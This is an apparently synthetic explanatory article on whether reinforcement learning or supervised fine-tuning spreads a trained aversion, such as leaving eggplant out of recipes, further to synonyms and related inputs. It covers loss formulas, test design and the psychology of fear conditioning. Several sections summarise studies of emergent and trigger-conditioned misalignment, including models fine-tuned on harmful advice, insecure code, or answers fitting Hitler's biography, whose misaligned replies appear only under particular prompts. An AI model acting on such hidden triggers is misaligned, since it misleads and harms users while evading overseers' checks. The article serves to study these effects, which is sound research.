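# How reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in spreading a learned behaviour to related inputs

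## The question, and how the two training methods work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token, and writes by drawing one token after another. It gets its general abilities from pretraining on a large body of text. Developers then adjust particular behaviours by further training, mostly in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers it is given. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

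Suppose a developer trains a model to keep garlic and butter out of its recipes, and the training covers no other ingredients. Will the model also avoid onions and margarine, and does the answer depend on whether the developer used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning?

In this case, the triggers are garlic and butter, which training ties to a behaviour. Onion and margarine are near neighbours, meaning they are close in meaning to a trigger but were not used in training. A learned aversion is a tendency to leave an ingredient out, and a learned preference is a tendency to choose one. Neither term implies that the model feels anything about the ingredient. Spread is any change that training causes in the model's behaviour on inputs that were not part of the training.

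The case is partly real. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model by both methods to leave out five ingredients, including garlic and butter, but tested no other ingredients. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison, which would use both methods to train on the same set of triggers and then test a graded series of synonyms. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes, and to interpret them it helps to know what each method does to a model's probabilities.

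### Training on supplied answers

*GFT* (2026), a paper on moving from imitation to reward-based training, gives the standard SFT loss. Written out for a dataset of $N$ examples, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_N\mid x_N)\Big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are their example answers. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. The letter $\pi$ comes from "policy", the RL term for the model. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives an average over the examples, and the formulas below use $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The minus sign makes the loss small when the example answers are probable.

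An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens (*SRFT*, 2025). If the example has "olive oil" and the model gives "olive" a probability of 0.02 there, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add about 0.7.

Training moves $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\nabla_\theta$ (the gradient) is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. Each SFT step therefore raises the log-probability of the supplied text. The loss has no term for garlic, which becomes less likely only because the examples have something else in its place and the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one.

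### Training on scored answers

For RL, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, state the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The dataset now holds only prompts. The model samples each answer itself, written $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, and a sampled answer is called a rollout. The reward $r(x,y)$ scores the rollout. In the second term, the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers is from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations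 remove the term by setting $\beta$ to zero.

With the KL term gone, the objective for one prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of this sum is the average, over the model's own answers, of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves that average unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, and a good choice of constant makes the estimate from a few samples much less noisy. The usual choice is something close to the average reward for the prompt. What remains is the advantage, $A(x,y)$, which records how much better or worse a rollout did than the others:

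$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, which differs from the SFT update only in $A$ and the source of $y$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), writes both methods as a single formula with a coefficient in front of each token's gradient. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT, while for GRPO it is the advantage plus a small correction from the KL term. A positive coefficient raises the log-probability of the text, and a negative one lowers it.

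SFT gives each example a weight of one when the text is drawn from the dataset. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the update as if the model had sampled the text itself, which adds a factor of one over the text's probability. An answer that the model would write once in a million attempts therefore gets full weight every time it appears in the dataset, whereas under RL the model would almost never sample it.

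### One update with numbers

GRPO computes the advantage within a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The numbers in the following example are invented. Given a prompt for a chicken stew recipe, the model writes eight recipes. A recipe gets a reward of 1 if it contains neither of the two banned ingredients, 0.5 if it contains one, and 0 if it contains both. The last row shows an SFT example for the same prompt.

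| Text | Banned ingredients | Also contains | Reward | Reward minus mean | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1 | none | margarine | 1 | +0.625 | +1.51 |
| Rollout 2 | none | onion | 1 | +0.625 | +1.51 |
| Rollout 3 | butter | onion | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
| Rollout 4 | garlic | olive oil | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
| Rollout 5 | both | onion | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Rollout 6 | both | onion | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
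| Rollout 7 | both | onion | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Rollout 8 | both | lemon | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| SFT example | none | onion, olive oil | – | – | +1 |

The eight rewards add up to 3, so their mean is 0.375. The squared differences from the mean add up to 1.375, and dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.172. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.415. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by 0.415 gives its advantage.

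Rollouts 3 and 4 each contain a banned ingredient, but the update still makes them more likely because they score above the group's average. Later in training, when most recipes score 1, the same two texts would get negative weights.

GRPO also gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. The line about margarine in rollout 1 gets +1.51 along with everything else in that recipe. Onion occurs in rollouts 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose weights add up to about −0.9. So this step, very roughly and if the recipes are of similar length, pushes margarine up and onion down, although the reward took no account of either. Another draw of eight recipes could reverse both signs. The SFT example pushes up onion and olive oil, with weight 1, because the person or program that wrote it happened to put them in. The near neighbours of a trigger may be present in the training text of both arms, and for different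 reasons. (That updates also carry over to prompts and words absent from the training text is a separate matter, to do with the parameters that inputs share.)

The two updates shrink under different conditions. An SFT example changes the model less as the model's probability for its tokens approaches one, but the example's weight stays at 1 however well the model already avoids garlic. In GRPO, once all eight recipes are free of garlic and butter, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the prompt. Agarwal's training code skipped such groups. The advantages are also zero if all eight recipes contain both ingredients, so the reward gives no direction for improvement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that RL cannot improve a model that never produces a rewarded answer. SFT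 avoids this problem because someone else wrote the answer.

Liu and colleagues also object to two divisions in the GRPO formula. Dividing each rollout's contribution by its length gives a long bad answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, so its weights would be the column of plain differences in the table.

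*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, goes further and describes a group split seven to one as having more effect on the update than an evenly split one. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that the division narrows the gap between the two groups without reversing it. With seven clean recipes and one that contains both ingredients, the clean ones get +0.38 each and the odd one gets −2.65. Ignoring signs, those weights total 5.3, against 8 for a group split four to four. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division does enlarge the push on the single odd rollout. A seven-to-one split is usual near the end of a run that trains an aversion, when garlic turns up in one recipe out of eight, and that recipe gets a penalty almost three times as large as any in the table.

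### Whose text the model learns from

Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current model, and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else. SFT on a fixed dataset is off-policy and RL is on-policy, but some methods fall in between. Chen and colleagues tested four methods, ordered here from most off-policy to most on-policy. In the first, they fine-tuned small models on the answers of a much larger one. In the second, they used correct answers that the starting model had written once, before training. In the third, the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of every pass through the data. The fourth was GRPO, which uses new rollouts at every step. Only GRPO is RL, but the last three methods all use text from the model or an earlier version of it.

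GRPO is not perfectly on-policy when it makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, because the model has changed by the second update. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. It clips this ratio to keep any single token's probability from moving too far. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio is 1 and the simple formula above holds.

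Whether the model writes its own training text and whether weights can be negative are separate choices. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested all four combinations on a science question-answering task. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the model's own text, and it uses negative weights. A simpler RL method is also on-policy but gives correct answers weight 1 and wrong ones weight 0, which amounts to SFT on the model's own freshly sampled correct answers. Ordinary SFT is off-policy and has no negative weights. SimPO is off-policy with negative weights, and trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside sources. Damage to the model's other abilities was similar for the two on-policy methods, and similar for the two off-policy ones, which suggests that it depends on the source of the text rather than on negative weights. Chen and colleagues reached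 the same view through other ablations.

That finding may not apply to aversions. Both experiments taught models to get things right, whereas an aversion involves leaving something out. In the stew example, only the RL arm includes text with garlic in it and directly discourages the model from producing that text. Neither experiment tested whether this affects how the model treats onions.

### Three things called generalisation

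Papers that compare SFT with RL often report that one of them "generalises" better, and the word covers at least three different measurements.

The one at issue here is spread: after training on garlic, what happens to onion?

A second is rule transfer, which means success on a changed version of a trained task. The best-known result is from Chu and colleagues (2025), and Lambert summarises their experiments in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. In one task the model combines four playing cards to reach 24, with jack, queen and king all counting as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another it navigates streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. On the navigation test, RL raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Unequal data may explain part of that gap. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking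 "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning, and SFT did as well as RL once it had as many rollouts to learn from. All of these tests have a right answer that the model has to find under new conditions, but there is no right answer about whether to leave out onions because garlic is banned.

The third is keeping old abilities. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, SFT gained 25.2 percentage points on the target task and lost 27.8 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 18.4 and lost 3.4.

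The literature does not always keep these senses separate. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, yet the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents their result as an explanation of "generalization performance". *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests rule transfer, using the card game with the changed face cards, but defines "out-of-distribution" performance as general abilities from pretraining. Its Llama model's score on the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and rose to 15.4% with RL afterwards. The paper interprets the fall as forgetting and the rise as recovery, but the same scores could also be explained by the model learning a rule too narrowly.

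The confusion matters for the garlic question because the related results suggest opposite answers. An untrained model routinely puts onion in a stew. If the aversion spreads to onion, the model has lost an old habit, and a sufficiently detailed test of retention would count that as damage. The finding that RL disturbs a model less is therefore weak evidence that RL would spread an aversion less far. From the navigation result, one might guess that RL would spread it further, but neither line of work tested synonyms.

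A behaviour can also spread too far. A developer who trains a model to refuse a few hundred harmful requests wants it to refuse other harmful requests that nobody thought to write down, but not to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process. In the recipe case, Agarwal's models also became much less likely to name the banned ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use, though nobody had set out to teach them this.

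## Building a test: triggers, near neighbours and controls

A test of spread measures a model's behaviour before and after training on inputs at different distances from the triggers. Eggplant is a better trigger than garlic or butter because it has a second everyday name in English, aubergine. Zucchini is a similar vegetable, and egg noodles share eggplant's first three letters but are a quite different food.

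The test prompts also have to mention the ingredient, because aubergine will seldom come up when a user just asks for a stew, whatever the training did. If the user writes "I have an aubergine to use up", the tester can count how many of the suggested recipes use it.

### Choosing the inputs

The first step is to choose several triggers, because single words can behave very differently. Cilantro, shrimp and garbanzo beans are useful because, like eggplant, they have second names: coriander, prawns and chickpeas. Half of the training runs can use the American names and test on the British ones, and the other half can do the reverse. This evens out any difference in how common the two names are.

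Some prompts and triggers are kept out of training. If a model is trained to avoid eggplant, held-out prompts about eggplant show whether it learned the aversion or only memorised its training answers. Held-out triggers are informative when the triggers have something in common. If a developer bans shellfish but trains the model only on shrimp and crab, and the model then uses lobster less often, this suggests that it has learned the category.

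The tester then writes inputs at increasing distance from each trigger, from a reworded request that still says "eggplant" to one unrelated to food. The tester also writes two kinds of input that fall outside this order. Look-alikes share the trigger's wording but not its meaning. Negated triggers mention the trigger only to say that it is absent, as in "eggplant-free pasta sauce".

A near neighbour counts as untrained only if it is missing from the training text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers about subjects such as economics to see whether its views on other subjects changed. They read the answers and ran a keyword filter to confirm that each set kept to its subject. In RL the model writes the text it is trained on, so the tester cannot check it in advance and has to save the rollouts and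 count the neighbours in them afterwards.

### Relative spread

Let $b(d)$ be how often the model shows the behaviour on inputs at distance $d$, with $d=0$ for the trained triggers. Relative spread is the change at distance $d$ divided by the change on the triggers:

$$S(d)=\frac{b_{\text{after}}(d)-b_{\text{before}}(d)}{b_{\text{after}}(0)-b_{\text{before}}(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the model's behaviour changed as much on inputs at that distance as it did on the triggers, and 0 means it did not change on those inputs. The value can also be negative, for example if a model that avoids eggplant starts to use more zucchini in its place.

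The following table uses invented numbers for three imaginary models that learned the same aversion in different ways. Before training, all three include any item the user offers in 80% of their answers. Each cell gives that percentage after training, with the relative spread in brackets.

| Input | Item offered | Spread by meaning | Spread by wording | Change on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
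| Trained trigger | eggplant | 5% (1.00) | 5% (1.00) | 5% (1.00) |
| Reworded request | eggplant | 8% (0.96) | 8% (0.96) | 8% (0.96) |
| Synonym | aubergine | 20% (0.80) | 77% (0.04) | 20% (0.80) |
| Same category | zucchini | 50% (0.40) | 80% (0.00) | 23% (0.76) |
| Same broad topic | bread | 74% (0.08) | 80% (0.00) | 20% (0.80) |
| Unrelated | a raincoat, for a packing list | 80% (0.00) | 80% (0.00) | 26% (0.72) |
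| Look-alike | egg noodles | 77% (0.04) | 35% (0.60) | 23% (0.76) |
| Negated trigger | eggplant-free sauce | 71% (0.12) | 14% (0.88) | 20% (0.80) |

Testing only eggplant and aubergine would not distinguish the first model from the third, which has stopped using what people offer it. The raincoat test distinguishes them. The look-alike and the negated trigger identify the second model, whose aversion is to a string of letters. Real models will probably show mixtures of the three.

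Percentage points can mislead when the inputs start from different levels. Suppose the model used some rare vegetable in 10% of recipes before training and in 1% afterwards. Its use fell by 9 points, compared with 75 for eggplant, so the relative spread is 9/75, or 0.12, even though the model now uses the vegetable a tenth as often. Log odds have no lower limit at zero. On that scale, eggplant changed by −4.33 (from 80% to 5%) and the rare vegetable by −2.40, so the relative spread is 0.55. Both scales are valid, but a comparison between methods should use only one. If training barely changed the behaviour on the triggers, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise.

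### What goes wrong without controls

Tests should include rephrased triggers because these can also set off the learned behaviour. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Saxena fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmful medical advice, with an instruction in each prompt to reply between a start tag and an end tag. The model then showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour produces broad bad behaviour. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.8% of the time when the prompt included the instruction and less than 0.2% of the time when it did not. With a close paraphrase of the instruction the rate was 11.2%, and with a vaguer one it was 10.0%, each about half the rate for the original wording.

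Saxena concludes that the model responds to the meaning of the instruction, but both paraphrases name the same two tags. In a second experiment, the trained instruction was to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% for that instruction and 23.8% when "quacks" replaced "looks". All the variants contain the word "duck", so the results are equally consistent with the model having learned the word or the idea. Testing an instruction to begin with "I had to duck" would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

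Graham and colleagues ran something like a look-alike test, and the result was positive. They asked their models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original model chose "right" 45% of the time. The figure was 49% after training on right-leaning economics answers in academic prose and 36% after training on left-leaning ones, even though the prompts used to write those answers had forbidden any mention of parties or partisan vocabulary. Choices between port and starboard also shifted, but choices between east and west did not.

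Negating an instruction can also fail to prevent the behaviour learned with it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with a fixed instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when that instruction was present, and they also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

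The unrelated inputs need as much care. The economics models of Graham and colleagues barely changed their answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The food-safety models' answers to control questions changed more. One of these models had learned accurate advice written in the tone of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous), its answers about health rose by 0.48 and its answers to the control questions by 0.27. The change on the control questions was more than half as large as the change on health, so a large part of the health change may reflect a new tone that affects every answer.

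Even a shift confined to the expected topics might be an effect of fine-tuning in general. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political beliefs, but they usually ended up with similar beliefs. If Terry had trained only one of them, its shift would have looked like an effect of the team preference. To correct for this, a tester can train a control model on similar data without the aversion, or with the opposite one, and subtract its change from both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Control data can also cause a political shift of its own, as when the balanced economics answers that Graham and colleagues used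 as a control moved their model to the right.

### Measuring distance

The table's rows are ordered by common sense, but drawing a curve requires numerical distances. One way to get them is to use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts used in similar contexts get similar lists. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. This takes little compute and works for any input, but opposites also occur in similar contexts, so "hot" tends to come out close to "cold", and "eggplant-free" close to "eggplant". Texts that look alike can also come out too close, because the embedding model processes text in fragments and the two may share some. A curve drawn against embedding distance can therefore mix spread to inputs with similar meanings and spread to inputs with similar wording.

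Human ratings have a different weakness. People rate eggplant and moussaka as highly related because they go together, even though they aren't the same sort of thing. The kind of rating also matters. In a thesis on conditioning in people, Smith found no relationship between how far a conditioned response spread and differences in the words' connotations, as measured on a standard set of rating scales. Smith says spread may instead follow word association, meaning how often people give one word in reply to the other. With any measure, it is safer to fix the distances before training and to check that the result holds under a second measure.

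### Broth and soup

Psychologists ran tests of this kind on people long before language models existed. The experiment closest to the design above is reported in *Generalisation of fear and avoidance along a semantic continuum*, in which Boyle, Roche and colleagues gave 28 volunteers mild electric shocks. Each volunteer saw two words on a screen, for example "broth" and "assist". A shock always followed "broth" and never followed "assist". After six showings of each word, the experimenters told the volunteers that they could avoid the shocks by pressing the space bar at the right time, then showed each word ten more times. Then, without warning, the synonyms "soup" and "help" began to appear among the old words. No shock followed "soup", even if the volunteer didn't press the space bar. Other volunteers saw different words, such as "fib" and its synonym "lie". The synonyms came from a database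 of word associations.

Volunteers avoided the trained word on almost 100% of showings, its synonym on 66%, and the safe word and its synonym on less than 2%. If avoidance of the safe words approximates behaviour before training, the relative spread to a synonym is about 0.65.

Few of the 26 people in the analysis were close to that average. Seven never pressed the key for the synonym, five pressed it on some showings, and 14 pressed it every time. Language model training runs can divide similarly. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with different random seeds and tested the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the resulting models never gave their name as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A test of spread therefore needs several runs per method, with each run's result reported separately.

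The result also depended on what the experimenters measured. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was not significantly lower for the synonym than for the trained word, so the fear seems to have spread further than the avoidance. Similarly, a model's probability of writing "aubergine" might fall a good deal before its recipes visibly change.

Each volunteer saw only one synonym of the trained word, so the results can't show how the response changes as words get further in meaning from the trained one. Mertens, Bouwman and Engelhard (2021) used a graded design in *Conceptual fear generalization gradients and their relationship with anxious traits*. They paired the Dutch word for "tiny" or "enormous" with a shock and tested words meaning small, medium and large.

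Riess (1940) tested the equivalent of look-alikes in people. The study conditioned a skin response to four words, then measured the response to a synonym and a homophone of each. For "surf", these were "wave" and "serf". The response grew by 346% on average for the trained words, 141% for the synonyms and 94.5% for the homophones. A test with only synonyms would have missed the considerable part of the effect that spread through sound alone.

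His table also shows that the result depends on the method of averaging. Dividing the mean for synonyms by the mean for trained words gives a relative spread of 0.41, while averaging the ratios for each word gives 0.55. The difference is mostly due to "style", because the response to it grew by 633% and the response to "fashion" grew by only 33%. For "freeze" and "chill" the ratio was 0.86. These figures are rough, with four to nine subjects per word, but a test on a handful of ingredients could be just as sensitive to the method of averaging.

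### Political beliefs at increasing distance

The closest thing to a graded test on language models is in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026), which covers models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models were tested on direct political questions, then broader questions about worldview, then a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift shrank with semantic distance from the training conversations, but the training still affected behaviour on the gender-bias task.

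A second group of models was trained on synthetic documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy or medical overdiagnosis as fact. Their sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on downstream tasks did not change. According to the study, training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on implanted facts does.

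The first result is encouraging for someone interested in aversions because it suggests that distance in meaning has some predictive value. However, it is weaker evidence than a graded series of synonyms would provide. A gender-bias task differs from a political question in task as well as subject, so the decline may partly reflect the change of task. The comparison between preferences and facts has a similar problem, because the two groups learned about different topics from different kinds of text. Both groups learned from supplied text, so the study has no RL arm for comparison.

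### When the training prompt becomes a trigger

A test can include all these inputs and still understate spread. Training prompts often share a feature unrelated to the trigger, such as a fixed opening line or a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message). A model trained to avoid eggplant on prompts with the same opening line may learn to avoid it mainly when that line is present.

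*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalisation, meaning that after fine-tuning, a behaviour is substantially stronger with the pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. The study reworked seven published setups on inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait in the training prompts so that the trait will not appear elsewhere. It also trained models with irrelevant fixed prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, to find out how much of the benefit came simply from having a fixed prompt.

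In one setup, models learned two traits together, for example answering in French and being playful, from about 10,000 examples. When every training request began with an irrelevant sentence and the test used a neutral line instead, some of the traits weakened or disappeared. When the test had no opening line, both traits disappeared. Irrelevant prompts had a moderate effect of the same kind in four other setups, which involved bad medical advice, insecure code, exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and persuasive writing. Results from a separate coding setup were inconclusive. In the last setup, models learned to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capitals, and irrelevant prompts made these traits carry over better to other questions.

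The effect is therefore common but not reliable, and each condition had only one training run. Its cause can also be hard to identify. In the insecure-code setup, emergent misalignment fell significantly when training used the model's default system prompt and the test used "You are a helpful assistant." Models trained with varied system prompts and tested with none still showed some of the effect, apparently because the markers that delimit a system prompt had become part of the pattern. All seven setups used SFT, so they don't show whether RL ties a behaviour to its prompts as tightly.

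To keep a model from bringing up an implanted fact everywhere, some developers put a special marker at the start of each training document. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes dropping the marker because models that had learned a fact often failed to use it in later tasks.

The error can be large. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code examples.

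A shared subject can work the same way as a shared phrase. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained a small Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with ordinary safe answers. They then asked it general questions, either alone or after one sentence about the user's situation. As a control, some of these sentences were about everyday life.

| Training data | Question alone | After an everyday sentence | After a sentence from the training domain |
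|---|---|---|---|
| Bad security advice | 1.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Bad legal advice | 2.9% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 5.6% | 11.7% | 58.2% |

Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers. In the security and legal cases, adding an everyday sentence had no effect, so the rise came from the subject of the domain sentence. The everyday sentence had some effect on the medical model, and a test without this control would have attributed that effect to the medical subject. Mai and Kaczér also checked whether the added sentence had turned a general question into a request for the kind of advice the model had been trained to give. Excluding those cases, the rates after a domain sentence were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

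The worst mistake in measuring relative spread is to measure the two figures in the ratio under different prompts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training lowers the use of eggplant by 75 points when the training prompt's opening line is present and by 30 when it is absent. For aubergine the falls are 45 and 18, so the relative spread is 0.60 in both conditions. A tester who takes the eggplant figure from the training logs, where the line is present, and the aubergine figure from a fresh test without the line will divide 18 by 75 and report 0.24.

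The ratio may differ with and without the training pattern, so it is worth running every input both ways, on the original model as well as the trained one. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* also recommends adding runs with irrelevant prompts as a baseline and making the change of prompt between training and test equally large for every model compared. If the SFT examples all begin with the same line and the RL prompts do not, a difference in how the two models treat aubergine may come from that line.

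## Matching the two methods so that the comparison is fair

If a model trained by RL to avoid eggplant also leaves out aubergine, and a model trained by SFT does not, the method may be the reason, but the two runs may also have differed in their prompts, in how many recipes each model learned from, or in how firmly each learned to avoid eggplant. Researchers who study reasoning have argued about such differences since *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). None of the experiments below tested synonyms, but they show which unmatched choices can create or remove a gap between the methods.

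### The card game and the street routes

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which reads text and images, on the 24-point card game GeneralPoints and the street-navigation task V-IRL. The prompt for each task states the rules, and they changed those rules for the test. Face cards, which had all counted as 10, counted instead as 11, 12 and 13, and the navigation task used "left" and "right" instead of compass directions.

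The SFT examples showed ideal answers at the first attempt. The RL arm used PPO, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO, and allowed the model up to five attempts. After a wrong formula, a checking program added an error message to the prompt. A correct formula earned 5 points, a valid formula with the wrong total lost 1, and an invalid one lost 3.

| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
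|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. A second set of tests kept the rules the same but changed what the model saw. After training on black suits, RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on a worldwide benchmark from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so these percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes, and the fall after SFT is a single route.

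The rule-change results measure rule transfer, not spread: a model that still counts a king as 10 has disregarded an instruction in its prompt.

Both arms also started from a model that had already had some SFT on the task, so the comparison was between more SFT and RL after SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Llama in the text card game, every run failed because the model's output was rambling and the checking program could find no answer to reward. RL also failed to fix a navigation model that had been through far too much SFT.

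The RL and SFT arms had equal estimated compute. Training on one token takes about six operations per model parameter, and generating one takes about two. For every token of RL training in the card game, Chu and colleagues counted six generated tokens. RL therefore used 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 operations per parameter for each training token, against 6 for SFT, so at equal compute the SFT arm trained on three times as many tokens. SFT's score on the changed rule fell as training went on, so the gap between the methods depends partly on how much training each one gets.

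The retries mattered too. With a single attempt, RL improved the score on the text card game under the changed rule by only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts and the same compute. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and error messages, and the score still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data. But these more varied examples all used one fixed rule for face cards.

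### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) start from that fixed rule in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves, but the test used other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

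After SFT on bare answers, Qwen solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones. Lin and colleagues then built a fake test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. The models had kept the skill but stopped responding to the part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

The remedy was to vary the training prompts. In each new training example, four random words replaced the names of the moves, and the prompt explained what each word meant. For the card game, the training prompts gave the face cards various values. Lin and colleagues also trained models on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives success rates for Qwen.

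| Training | Ordinary Sokoban | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Cards, J = Q = K = 7 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers, fixed prompts | 98% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| SFT, bare answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 70% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, fixed prompts | 100% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after a little SFT | 90% | 69% | 87% | 80% |

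Varied prompts solve the renaming problem, but they barely raise the score in the last column, the test that Chu and colleagues used. Numbers above 10 never came up in training, so the model has to do new arithmetic as well as attend to the prompt. Worked reasoning did raise that score.

The RL model also reasoned before it answered, so its closest match is the SFT model in the third row, which is ahead in all four columns. RL led by 55% to 22% in a harder test that used arbitrary symbols for the moves. SFT's lead in the table also means less than it appears to. The worked reasoning came from a third model already trained with RL on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues also report, for each method, the checkpoint with the best average over these tests, which hides any later collapse. And with Llama, RL reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban, against 99% for SFT on worked reasoning. It had hardly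 learned the original task, so its poor results on the renamed puzzles are weak evidence about transfer.

Fixed prompts can distort a comparison in two ways. In the experiments on conditionalisation, a constant opening line became part of the trigger. In Sokoban, the models learned to ignore a constant instruction.

### Length of training, quality of data, size of model

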